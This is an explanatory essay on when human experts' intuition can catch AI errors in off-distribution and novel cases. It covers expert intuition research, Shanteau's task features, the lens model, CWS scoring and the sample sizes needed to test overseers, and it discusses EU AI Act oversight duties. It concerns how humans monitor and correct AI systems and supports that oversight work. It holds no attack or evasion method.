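# Valid Expert Intuition and Human Anomaly Detection in Novel Situations

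## What expert intuition is, and why unfamiliar situations test it

In human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, a person watches what the system does and can correct, override or stop it. The idea predates modern AI, and researchers have studied it for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, observe that people in many fields now regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. It appeals to people largely because they expect an experienced person to sense when something is wrong, often before being able to say what.

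That expectation matters most where the AI is weakest. A system that learns from examples tends to be least reliable off-distribution, meaning on cases that differ from its training data, and the person is there for those cases. But a case that is rare in the training data may also be rare in the world. The person may then never have met it either, and it is unclear how their experience would help.

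### Intuition as recognition

Expert intuition is a judgement that an experienced person reaches immediately, without deliberately weighing reasons. For example, a firefighter may feel that a house is dangerous, or a nurse may feel that an infant is ill. In 1992, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon set out the standard account of how this happens. The situation provides a cue, a feature that carries information about what is happening or what will happen next. The cue gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had spent their careers on opposite sides of the subject, both endorsed this definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

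On this view, a nurse who spots an infection recognises it much as anyone recognises that a friend looks tired, and she may be just as unable to list the features she noticed. This kind of recognition can draw on a very large memory. Simon and William Chase estimated in 1973 that a chess master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns on sight, and that a strong player needs about a decade of serious play to learn them.

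If intuitive answers come from memory, an overseer facing a case unlike any they remember has no stored answer to draw on. An answer may well come to mind anyway. Kahneman and Klein point out that people who lack the relevant skill still have quick and convincing intuitions, which come from general rules of thumb rather than experience of the task. People can't tell from the feeling alone which kind of intuition they are having.

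### Two research traditions

Naturalistic decision-making is the research tradition that studies how experienced people make decisions in real work, and it tends to stress their successes. It grew out of Adriaan de Groot's studies of chess masters, published in 1946. De Groot found that grandmasters could generally identify the most promising moves quickly, while mediocre players often did not consider the best moves at all. Forty years later, Klein and two colleagues found something similar in fire company commanders, who usually thought of a single plausible action and checked it by imagining it carried out. Researchers in this tradition mostly use field observation and structured interviews to try to identify the cues that experts use but cannot readily name. They have also studied failures, and the movement took shape at a meeting in 1989, after the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes*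 had mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner and the US Navy had started a research programme on decisions under stress.

The heuristics and biases tradition studies systematic errors of judgement, often by comparing people with statistical rules. Kahneman and Klein trace its sceptical attitude to a 1954 monograph by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the forecasts of human judges, most of them clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The outcomes they forecast ranged from academic success to violence. The formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every case.

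Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he was getting to know each candidate and was sure he could predict how they would do. The Davidson Institute's *Daniel Kahneman psychologist who transformed economic thinking* describes the monthly meetings at which the officer school gave the psychologists feedback. Each time, they learned that their ability to predict performance was negligible. The feeling of insight persisted despite this feedback, and Kahneman named it the illusion of validity.

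The two traditions differ partly because they judge expertise by different standards. Naturalistic researchers usually define an expert as someone whom colleagues recognise as among the best in the field. Heuristics-and-biases researchers prefer to compare the professional with a model that makes the best possible use of the same information. A clinician can outperform every novice on the ward and still do worse than the model, so colleagues' admiration for an overseer does not establish how well that overseer would do against an algorithm.

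### What Kahneman and Klein agreed on

Kahneman and Klein worked together for several years expecting to disagree, but found that they mostly agreed. They described their sharpest remaining differences as emotional. Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident pseudo-experts brought down, and Klein enjoyed hearing about bureaucratic procedures failing. They concluded that researchers in their two traditions had focused on different kinds of intuition, and that two conditions separate skilled intuition from the rest.

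One condition is that the environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues. A burning building about to collapse very probably gives early signs, as does an infant about to fall ill. Share prices offer no such signs, because the current price would already reflect any public information that could predict future prices. A regular environment can still be very uncertain, and Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples.

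The other condition is that the person must have had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice and quick, unambiguous feedback. People can fail to meet this condition even in a trade that easily meets the first. Their example is a crew of firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Fire behaves as regularly there as anywhere else, but the crew have had no opportunity to learn how such a building responds to it.

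Kahneman and Klein also still disagreed somewhat about unusual cases. In a joint interview with McKinsey, Kahneman said that he would be wary of experts' intuition except on matters they had dealt with many times before, and that he trusted it less than Klein did when problems were unique or nearly unique. But Klein still saw a gut feeling as a data point that a person must deliberately evaluate before acting. Kahneman replied that under time pressure there may be no choice but to follow it. Anyone who supervises a fast automated system is likely to be in that position.

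The two men also agreed, up to a point, about algorithms. They accepted that algorithms do better than people where cues are weak and noisy, because a formula applies weak cues consistently, and where the environment is so predictable that occasional lapses of attention are the main source of error. They set demanding conditions for using an algorithm, including that changing circumstances are unlikely to make it obsolete. They also wanted people to supervise any algorithm that replaces human judgement, monitoring both its performance and changes in the environment. But they warned that this is hard to sustain, because people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, which researchers call automation bias. A supervisor who could have recognised a problem intuitively may therefore miss it by not paying enough attention.

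### Off-distribution and novel are different things

Suppose a hospital buys an infection-warning system trained on the records of adult patients and runs it on a ward for newborns. Every baby is off-distribution for the system. Its scores will look normal, but some may be systematically wrong. For a study published in 1993, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed nurses in neonatal intensive care and identified a range of cues that the nurses used to detect infection before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman and Klein report that a few of these cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A system trained on adults could therefore mistake these signs of infection for signs of health.

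The nurse on that ward has seen plenty of sick newborns, and nothing about the case is new to her. Human oversight is most promising in cases like this. A situation is novel if it lies outside the experience of the person judging it, so a case can be off-distribution for the machine without being novel for the nurse. An infection that no ward had ever recorded would be both. An assessor therefore learns little about the overseer from knowing only that a case is off-distribution for the AI. The assessor also has to know what the overseer has met before, and the answer can change over time, since Gaube and colleagues note that a system's performance may also degrade gradually as conditions drift away from those of its training.

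### Noticing, diagnosing and choosing

Noticing that a case is new, working out what is happening, and choosing well are separate achievements. Researchers use the term "anomaly detection" for noticing alone, when a person sees that a situation departs from what they expected but does not yet know what is wrong.

Experts may be better at noticing anomalies in unfamiliar situations than at diagnosing them. Noticing that something does not fit requires a good memory of what normal looks like, which long experience of ordinary cases can supply, whereas diagnosis requires knowledge of the abnormal case itself. Klein regards the ability to recognise an anomaly as one of the marks of real expertise, and he and Kahneman cite descriptions of physicians who realise that a patient fits no familiar category and then deliberately search for the true diagnosis. In those accounts, intuition detects the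 problem and slower reasoning works out what it is, if there is time. Kahneman and Klein doubt, however, that people are any good at noticing when their own intuitions have no basis.

How much an overseer must do depends on the arrangement. Gaube and colleagues distinguish error detection, in which a person identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it, from handover, in which the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Noticing a problem may be enough if there is a safe way to respond, such as halting a machine or sending a scan to a second radiologist. After a handover, the person has to do the whole job, possibly within seconds. Some decisions have no safe default. An officer who senses something odd about an approaching aircraft still has to decide whether to fire, and either choice may kill people.

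### A law that relies on overseers to detect anomalies

The European Union's AI Act makes the expectation a legal requirement. *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to monitor their operation, with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and halt the system in a safe state. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The article does not specify how many anomalies an overseer should catch, or distinguish anomalies that a competent person could recognise from those that nobody has seen before.

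As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards for compliance were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the same dates. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

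The AI Act does not cover air defence. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* quotes the clause that excludes any AI system used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, a law firm's copy of part of the Act's preamble, explains that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military uses. Article 14 therefore does not bind people who operate missile batteries, but it is evidence of what lawmakers think human overseers can do.

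### The claim to test

The worry about oversight, stated as a testable claim, is that experts fail on the same off-distribution cases where AI fails. Taken literally, this means that when the AI is wrong on such a case, the expert is nearly always wrong too. A weaker version is that the expert errs more often on the cases the AI gets wrong than on the cases it gets right.

The number of AI errors an expert can catch depends on how much the expert's errors overlap with the AI's. Suppose that, in 100 off-distribution cases, the AI gets 30 wrong and an expert working alone gets 20 wrong. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the expert should be wrong on about 6 of the AI's 30 failures and right on the other 24. If the expert's 20 errors all fall among the AI's 30, the expert is right on only 10. The expert's overall accuracy is 80% either way, so an organisation cannot tell from that figure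 which situation it is in. The counts of 24 and 10 are also best cases, since an expert who has seen the AI's answer may be inclined to accept it.

There are plausible reasons on each side. People and machines both learn from past cases, so neither learns much about a case that hardly ever occurs. Yet they learn from different past cases, as the nurse and the adult-trained system do. The question has to be settled for a particular person, system and kind of work, through six checks. Their order matters because, for instance, there is no point in asking whether somebody has learned a reliable intuition if nobody could learn one in that environment.

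1. Can the environment teach a reliable intuition?
2. Has this particular person had the practice and feedback needed to learn it, and is there any evidence that they did?
3. How do experienced people notice that something does not fit, and are the cues they depend on available to someone who is supervising an AI?
4. How often is the expert's alarm right, and how much more often does the expert raise it when something is wrong than when nothing is?
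5. In what ways do experts go wrong when a situation is new to them, and how far can training change that?
6. Do this person and this AI fail on the same cases?

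## Checking whether the environment can teach a reliable intuition

Practice cannot teach a person a pattern that does not exist, so the first thing to check is the environment. Kahneman and Klein call an environment highly valid if objectively identifiable cues have stable relationships with later events or with the results of possible actions.

Coin tosses offer no such cues. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that people may guess a few tosses correctly but cannot keep it up, because there is nothing to learn.

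Poker is valid in this sense despite its uncertainty. Players don't know the next card, but the odds are stable, so they get better at spotting favourable bets with experience. A skilled player who always takes a bet that wins 60% of the time will still lose it 40% of the time. A single outcome, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about the quality of an expert's judgement.

It can be hard to tell in advance how valid an environment is. The result was not obvious when the psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying experts' political and economic forecasts. Fifteen years later, it was clear that the experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the environment, arguing that large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast.

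Validity also depends on the exact question. In Larrick and Feiler's example, earnings, market growth and the going ratio of prices to earnings give a financial analyst good cues to what a company's shares should be worth now, but almost no basis for predicting changes in the price. An assessor should therefore ask about the particular judgement the overseer has to make, not about the field as a whole.

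### Where experience helps and where it does not

The psychologist James Shanteau looked for what separates fields with real experts from fields without them. In *Competence in experts* (1992), he argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied people in static domains, such as physicists.

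Kahneman and Klein list the occupations in Shanteau's review. Shanteau found evidence of expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. He thought the following features of their tasks explained the difference.

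| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly |
|---|---|
| The thing they judge stays the same | It changes |
| They judge objects | They judge behaviour |
| Experts agree about what they are looking at | Experts disagree |
| The problem is fairly predictable | It is less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The task repeats | The task is unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
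| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| The problem breaks down into parts | It does not |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

The table is a useful prompt but not a tested theory. Shanteau chose features that fitted the occupations on his lists, and many of these features tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which ones matter. Some occupations also fit poorly, such as test pilots, whose work is hardly static. Still, a new kind of AI failure is a unique task, so it belongs in the right-hand column even if the rest of the job is routine.

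Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein believe such mixed results are the rule. Accuracy also varies within medicine. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) puts diagnostic error at 1–2% in visual specialities such as radiology and dermatology, and at around 15% in many other areas. It attributes the gap partly to differences in signal-to-noise ratio.

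### Kind and wicked learning environments

Valid cues are of little use if experience teaches the wrong lesson about them. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a physician in an early 20th-century New York hospital who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early. He believed that the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt patients' tongues before making his predictions. He was always right because he was infecting the patients with his unwashed hands.

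Robin Hogarth had used this story in 2001 to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind learning environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and links outcomes to the judgements that led to them. The typhoid physician had plenty of feedback, and all of it confirmed his theory. A perfect record can therefore be worthless as evidence of skill if the expert's actions affect the outcome.

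Hogarth and colleagues compare the setting in which a person learns with the setting in which they later use what they learned. They call the environment kind if the two settings match, apart from random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically. In their main example, a manager hires people based on a test but never sees how the rejected candidates would have performed. The people hired may do well because they get excellent mentors, which makes the test look better than it is. The applicant pool may also change without the manager noticing, for instance if the local university lowers its admission standards.

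More experience helps with random noise but may not help with a systematic mismatch. Environments that change over time are usually wicked, although they can be kind if the change follows a pattern people can learn, as the seasons do.

Human overseers can easily face the same problem as the manager. When they stop a machine, they often never learn what would have happened otherwise, and when they let it run, they may hear only about the errors that someone complained about. Novel situations add a mismatch, because the setting in which the overseer learned did not include such cases.

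Detecting infection in children, a standard example of skilled intuition, also has some wicked features. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body injures itself in response to an infection. Sokol and colleagues explain that the current criteria for children require organ dysfunction and a confirmed or suspected infection, and that an infection counts as suspected if a physician has ordered a microbiological test. A doctor's suspicion therefore helps determine whether the case counts as sepsis, so the final diagnosis is a poor check on that suspicion.

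They also say that many current indicators of sepsis have poor predictive value, whereas Kahneman and Klein are confident that early signs of infection exist. Both could be right if experienced staff notice signs outside the standard indicators. Neonatal nurses described some cues in the interviews that had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

### The lens model

Psychologists have a way to separate what a person gets from a known set of cues from what they get elsewhere. It is called the lens model, and it comes from work by Egon Brunswik published in 1952. Suppose a nurse rates how likely each of several hundred infants is to have an infection, and a researcher has every infant's temperature, heart rate and breathing rate. The researcher finds the weighted sum of these cues that best predicts which infants are infected, and a second weighted sum that best predicts the nurse's ratings.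 The lens model equation, which dates from 1964, combines the two:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- **r** is the nurse's accuracy, measured as the correlation between her ratings and the outcomes. A value of 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. It is not a percentage of correct answers.
- **Re** is the predictability of the environment, measured as the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues.
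- **Rs** is the nurse's consistency, measured as the correlation between her ratings and the weighted sum that best imitates them.
- **G** is the match between the two weighted sums, measured as the correlation between their predictions. It is high if she gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is above zero if the nurse's departures from her own formula tend to be in the right direction, for instance because she has noticed an infant's colour, which is not among the recorded cues.

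If G is 0.95, Re is 0.8, Rs is 0.9 and C is 0, the nurse's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.68. If she moves to a ward where the cues keep their relative weights but are much weaker, so that Re is 0.3, her accuracy falls to 0.26, although her skill has not changed. A statistical rule that gives the same cues the best possible weights has an accuracy equal to Re, so its accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.30.

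If the nurse also has information from outside those cues, so that C is 0.4, the second half of the equation adds about 0.17 on the new ward, bringing her accuracy there to about 0.42.

| | Nurse using only the shared cues | Nurse with outside information | Statistical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar ward (Re 0.8) | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| New ward (Re 0.3) | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

A person can avoid the AI's failure only by drawing on something the AI lacks, such as a cue it does not receive or experience of a different population. That experience matters when a shift changes what the cues mean as well as how strong they are. A nurse who uses the same cues in the same way as the AI will fail when it does, however experienced she is.

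Outside information is also easy to overlook in ordinary testing. On the familiar ward, the nurse who has it scores 0.79 and the rule scores 0.80, so she seems to add nothing. She is clearly better than the rule only after the recorded cues weaken. That advantage assumes that C stays at 0.4 on the new ward. An assessor would need evidence for this, because a change that weakens the recorded cues may weaken the unrecorded ones too.

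### What the tests found

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), the working version of a meta-analysis they published in 2008, combines lens model results from 78 papers spanning about five decades. The results cover 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgements. On average, accuracy was 0.55, predictability 0.79, consistency 0.80 and matching 0.81. People were therefore fairly good at using the cues the researchers had measured.

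The average C was only 0.05, partly because Karelaia and Hogarth counted it as zero for the many experiments that did not report it. C averaged 0.17 in environments with experts and 0.03 in those with novices. This fits the idea that experts know things the formula leaves out, although the experts were no more accurate overall.

C was also higher when people had to find or assess the cues themselves (0.13) than when the researchers supplied the values (0.03). In tasks with more than three cues, people who had to obtain the cues themselves had an accuracy of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for people who were given them. The tasks differed in other ways, so these results don't prove that gathering cues makes people more accurate, but they are a reason to worry about an overseer who sees only a screen of the AI's own inputs.

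A high C can arise because a person has outside information or because they combine the recorded cues in ways that a weighted sum cannot capture, for example by treating a fever as serious only if the heart rate is also high. Many AI systems can learn such combinations, so a C measured against a simple formula may overstate how much information the person has that the AI lacks.

Formulas are also more consistent than people. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula to imitate each clinician and tested both on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the clinicians' own policies without the random variation. Karelaia and Hogarth estimate that replacing the people in their studies with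 such formulas would raise average accuracy from 0.55 to 0.64.

In 2000, William Grove and four colleagues published a larger comparison of human judgement with mechanical prediction, covering 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The mechanical method was clearly better in 63 studies, the clinicians were better in 8, and there was no real difference in 65.

Kahneman and Klein do not think this shows that clinicians are inept. The tasks were mostly noisy or very complex, and the formulas were often wrong too. They also know of no study in this tradition in which clinicians missed a highly valid cue that the formula used. Because a formula needs a body of similar past cases, these comparisons offer little evidence about cases unlike any in the records. For routine cases, though, an assessor should start by assuming that a good formula will do at least as well as the expert.

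Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to do best when validity is either very low or very high. Loan decisions are an example of very low validity, since few borrowers default and each cue is only weakly informative. People may miss such cues altogether, and in the field studies that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, they were less consistent in less predictable environments.

Kahneman and Klein give automatic transport in airports as an example of very high validity. The lens model equation shows that a person can add little in such a setting. If environmental predictability (Re) is 0.99 and the person's consistency is 0.97, outside information with a C of 0.4 adds only about 0.01 to the person's accuracy.

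Under the equation, outside information can contribute far more when Re is low, but only if such information exists. Low validity can mean that the AI's inputs are poor, in which case a person with better inputs may do well. It can also mean that nothing observable would help, as with long-term political forecasts. An assessor who measures only the AI's inputs cannot tell which is the case.

If people can learn only the patterns an activity contains, practice should matter more in predictable activities. Macnamara et al. (2014) tested this in *Deliberate Practice and Performance* by combining 88 studies, which had 11,135 participants in total. In the figures they first published, deliberate practice explained 24% of the differences in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling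 an aviation emergency.

The pattern fits the theory but is indirect evidence for it. Macnamara et al. used "predictability" to mean how much the situation can change while a person is acting and how wide the range of possible actions is. An aviation emergency could score low on that measure and still have valid cues. Only 7 of their 157 correlations came from professions, and most of the studies relied on people's memories of how much they had practised.

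### Gigerenzer's case for simple rules

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that more information does not necessarily make a model predict better. In his view, complex models do well in stable environments with plenty of data, but simple human rules of thumb predict better when the future may not resemble the past. A complex model has more quantities to estimate than a simple rule, so it is more likely to fit chance patterns in its data instead of real ones.

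In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested this on 20 real-world problems, such as predicting which of two schools has the higher dropout rate. They compared multiple regression, which weights all the cues, with a rule called take-the-best, which goes through the cues in order of validity and decides using the first one that distinguishes the two options. Regression was more accurate on the data used to fit it, at 77% correct to 75%, but take-the-best was more accurate on new data, at 71% to 68%.

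Gigerenzer's favourite example of an unstable world is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu-related visits to doctors from online searches. Its designers had fitted it to years in which flu peaked in winter, and it underestimated the swine flu outbreak that began in the spring of 2009. Gigerenzer and his colleagues later found that using the latest reported figure as the estimate gave a smaller average error.

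These results are good evidence against trusting a complex model merely because it fits past data well. They are weaker evidence for trusting human experts, because the best performer in each case was a fixed rule that a computer can apply more consistently than people. People may also apply such rules poorly. Karelaia and Hogarth found that human accuracy was lowest, at 0.51, in environments where the most important cues far outweighed the rest, which is where take-the-best should work well. They concluded that using such a rule correctly takes some expertise.

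In 2018, Paula Parpart and colleagues added a mathematical reply. They showed that take-the-best and similar rules are extreme cases of a family of statistical models that differ in how strongly they discount the data. In their simulations, models that gave some information less weight did better than rules that ignored it. On this account, simple rules beat regression because they avoid overfitting, and a well-designed complex model can avoid it too.

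A simple rule also fails if a change breaks the link between its cue and the outcome. Hogarth and colleagues note that successful rules of thumb exploit what the learning setting and the later setting have in common. Gigerenzer's argument therefore gives an assessor a good reason to test a simple rule alongside the AI and the expert, but the assessor still needs to ask what the expert knows that neither the rule nor the AI uses.

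### Questions to ask of a task

1. What exactly must the person judge, and will anyone be able to establish afterwards whether they were right?
2. Has any person or formula predicted the outcome better than chance on new cases? If many have tried and none has succeeded, the task probably has little validity.
3. Do the cues still mean what they meant when people learned them, and what could change that?
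4. Which outcomes does nobody ever see, such as what would have happened if the overseer had not stepped in?
5. Can the person's own actions make their predictions come true?
6. Which useful cues does the AI not receive, and can the overseer still observe them from where they work?
7. How well does a simple rule do with the same information? If it matches the expert even when conditions change, what is the expert adding?

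## Checking whether a particular person has learned it

An overseer may work in an environment with valid cues and still not have learned them. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to become good judges of players, yet many overlooked important variables and gave too much weight to players' appearance. An assessor therefore needs to find out what practice and feedback a person has had and then look for direct evidence of skill.

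### Practice and feedback

The number of cases a person needs depends on the job. Larrick and Feiler explain that researchers arrived at the popular figure of 10,000 hours or ten years for mastery by finding people who were already experts and counting their hours, so it probably describes gifted people better than average ones. Some chess players became grandmasters after only 3,000 hours. Simpler kinds of recognition take far less practice, and Kahneman and Klein point out that a child can learn to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of examples.

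Practice also has to be varied. Larrick and Feiler describe how people stop improving once their work stops challenging them. A doctor who spends 10,000 hours on simple cases does not become an expert diagnostician, and an experienced city driver is not ready for the Indianapolis 500. To keep improving, people need deliberate practice, which means consciously working on a specific task that is unfamiliar but relevant to future challenges. Someone with twenty years of service may therefore have spent only a few of them learning. In some early studies, practising clinical psychologists were no better at diagnosis than psychology students.

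Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, say that experts learn from feedback that is direct, personal, unambiguous and immediate. Weather forecasters get this kind of feedback, because each forecast is attributed to the person who made it and they soon see whether it was right. An overseer who passes suspicious cases to another department and never hears the result gets no such feedback, however many cases they see.

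An assessor can ask how many cases of the relevant kind the person has judged, how often they learned the true outcome, and how soon. The count can also include cases the person has imagined or discussed with colleagues, because Kahneman and Klein believe that fire commanders learn from these as well as from real fires.

### Skilled at one task but not another

Auditors who are better at checking accounts than at spotting fraud have what Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise", which is skill at some tasks in a job but not others. Weather forecasters are another example, since they predict temperature and rain better than hail.

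Klein is mainly interested in experts who do their usual task in an unfamiliar situation, such as a physician facing a disease she has never seen. Kahneman is more interested in professionals who use their knowledge for a different task. For example, an intelligence analyst may know a conflict well and get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements, but feedback on long-term forecasts is late, sparse and ambiguous. Success with short-term judgements can make the analyst overconfident about long-term forecasts.

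Both problems can arise in human oversight. A radiologist who reads scans well may have to judge whether an AI has read a scan correctly, which is a somewhat different task. Occasionally the scan will be of a kind she has never seen. Her record of reading ordinary scans is only indirect evidence that she can check the AI's reading or judge an unfamiliar kind of scan. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals and their observers both find it hard to tell where the real skill ends.

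### Why confidence is weak evidence

Asking the overseer how sure they are is not enough. Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right only about 70% of the time.

Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is rather than how good. Flimsy, redundant evidence can therefore be very convincing. For example, an AI's alert, its written explanation and a dashboard chart may all agree because they rely on the same faulty sensor.

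They also argue that experts are good at detecting broken patterns in the world but not at detecting which of their own intuitions come from skill. An expert notices an anomaly by comparing a situation with what is typical, and experience makes people better at this. To judge an intuition, the expert would have to know where it came from, and can't tell that from the feeling itself. Many people also fail to check answers that they could check in seconds. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of the students at top American universities say that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5 cents.

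In Klein's experience, however, weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist making judgements outside their area of competence. A structural engineer knows when to consult a chemical engineer, or another structural engineer who works with different materials. These professions have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes.

Both views can be right. The engineer can see that a material is unfamiliar without examining the source of an intuition. Overseers may know their limits when something visible marks the case as unusual, such as a patient's age, but not when a new kind of case looks ordinary. Klein's observation also does not measure how often such experts are right to decline. An assessor could check whether an overseer has ever declined to judge a case, and whether the overseer was right to do so.

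### Ways to test one person

Colleagues' opinions are the easiest evidence to collect. Burgman and colleagues tested these opinions in six workshops with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology. The experts briefly described their background, then privately rated how well they and the others would do on questions about their field. Their ratings of themselves closely matched those they got from others, with a correlation of 0.85. In every workshop, people with more years of experience tended to get higher ratings.

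The experts then answered between five and ten questions with known numerical answers. The ratings did not correlate significantly with accuracy in any workshop. With such small groups, the study could have missed a modest relationship, and in four of the six, the more highly rated experts were somewhat more accurate in their final answers. The questions also tested knowledge of facts, not recognition of situations. Even so, the study suggests that reputation is mostly a guide to how experienced a person is.

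A scored track record is better evidence, if someone can establish the right answers independently of the person's verdict. The cases should look the way the person sees them at work. Larrick and Feiler describe a 2004 experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, from written lists of the features in them, or from a list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list first, but family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list than with the photograph alone. A test based on written summaries could therefore underestimate an expert.

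Calibration is the match between a person's stated confidence and their results. If a nurse is well calibrated, about 90% of the judgements she is 90% sure of will be correct. Testing this also requires scored cases. Good calibration doesn't prove skill, however. If 5% of the infants on a ward have an infection, a nurse who puts every infant's risk at 5% is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which ones are infected.

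Often nobody knows the right answers. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* notes that an external standard is seldom available in the fields where experts work, which is why people need experts in the first place. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index, developed by David Weiss and James Shanteau, does not require one. It measures whether a person responds differently to different cases and similarly to the same case. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, give the formula:

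CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

To calculate it, an assessor shows the person *n* cases *k* times each and asks for a numerical rating every time:

- discrimination = k · Σ(mᵢ − M)² / (n − 1)
- inconsistency = ΣΣ(xᵢⱼ − mᵢ)² / (n(k − 1))

Here xᵢⱼ is the person's *j*th rating of case *i*, mᵢ is their average rating of that case, and M is the average of all their ratings. Suppose two nurses each rate four infants' risk of infection twice, on a scale from 0 to 100.

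| | Nurse A's two ratings | Nurse B's two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Infant 1 | 20, 24 | 12, 32 |
| Infant 2 | 40, 36 | 28, 48 |
| Infant 3 | 60, 64 | 52, 72 |
| Infant 4 | 80, 76 | 68, 88 |

Their average ratings for each infant are identical, so both have a discrimination of about 1,237. Nurse A's inconsistency is 8 and nurse B's is 200, so nurse A's index is about 155 and nurse B's is about 6.

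A serious weakness of the index is that it does not measure accuracy. If nurse A had learned the signs backwards and gave the healthiest infants the highest ratings, her index would still be 155. Weiss and colleagues accept that a high score is necessary for expertise but does not guarantee it. A person who remembers their earlier answers will also seem more consistent than they are.

Weiss and colleagues compared the index with true accuracy on two tasks with right answers. The two rankings correlated at 0.46 for 20 students doing mental arithmetic and at 0.68 for 12 golfers putting at targets. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in weather scenarios. The three groups' index scores did not differ significantly, and pilots with more flight experience did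 not score higher. Perhaps flying had not taught the pilots to judge these risks, or the index did not detect what they had learned. The index is therefore more useful for ruling people out than for certifying them.

### How many cases a test needs

Luck has a large effect on short track records. A person whose true accuracy is 70% has a 38% chance of getting at least eight out of ten cases right. For someone whose true accuracy is 80%, the chance is 68%.

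Suppose an organisation wants overseers who are more than 70% accurate, and a candidate's true accuracy is 80%. The assessor wants a test that wrongly passes a 70% performer only 5% of the time and correctly passes an 80% performer 80% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of scored cases is:

n = [(1.645 · √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 · √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 119

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% requirements. An overseer who judges ten cases a day and learns the outcome of each can reach 119 cases in 12 working days. At one case a week it takes more than two years, and at one case a year it takes 119 years.

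Comparing two people takes even more cases, about 231 separate ones for each person. Larger differences are easier to detect. Eight cases are enough to distinguish 90% accuracy from coin-tossing by the same standards, but collecting them would still take eight years if the event happens once a year.

Expertise is often fractionated, meaning that a person can be skilled at some tasks in a field but not others. This makes it harder to collect enough cases, because each kind of task has to be scored separately. A thousand scored temperature forecasts are little evidence of skill at predicting hail. For rare events, an assessor has to rely on simulations, which can provide enough cases but only show how well the person handles the simulated version of the event.

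### How using AI can erode skill

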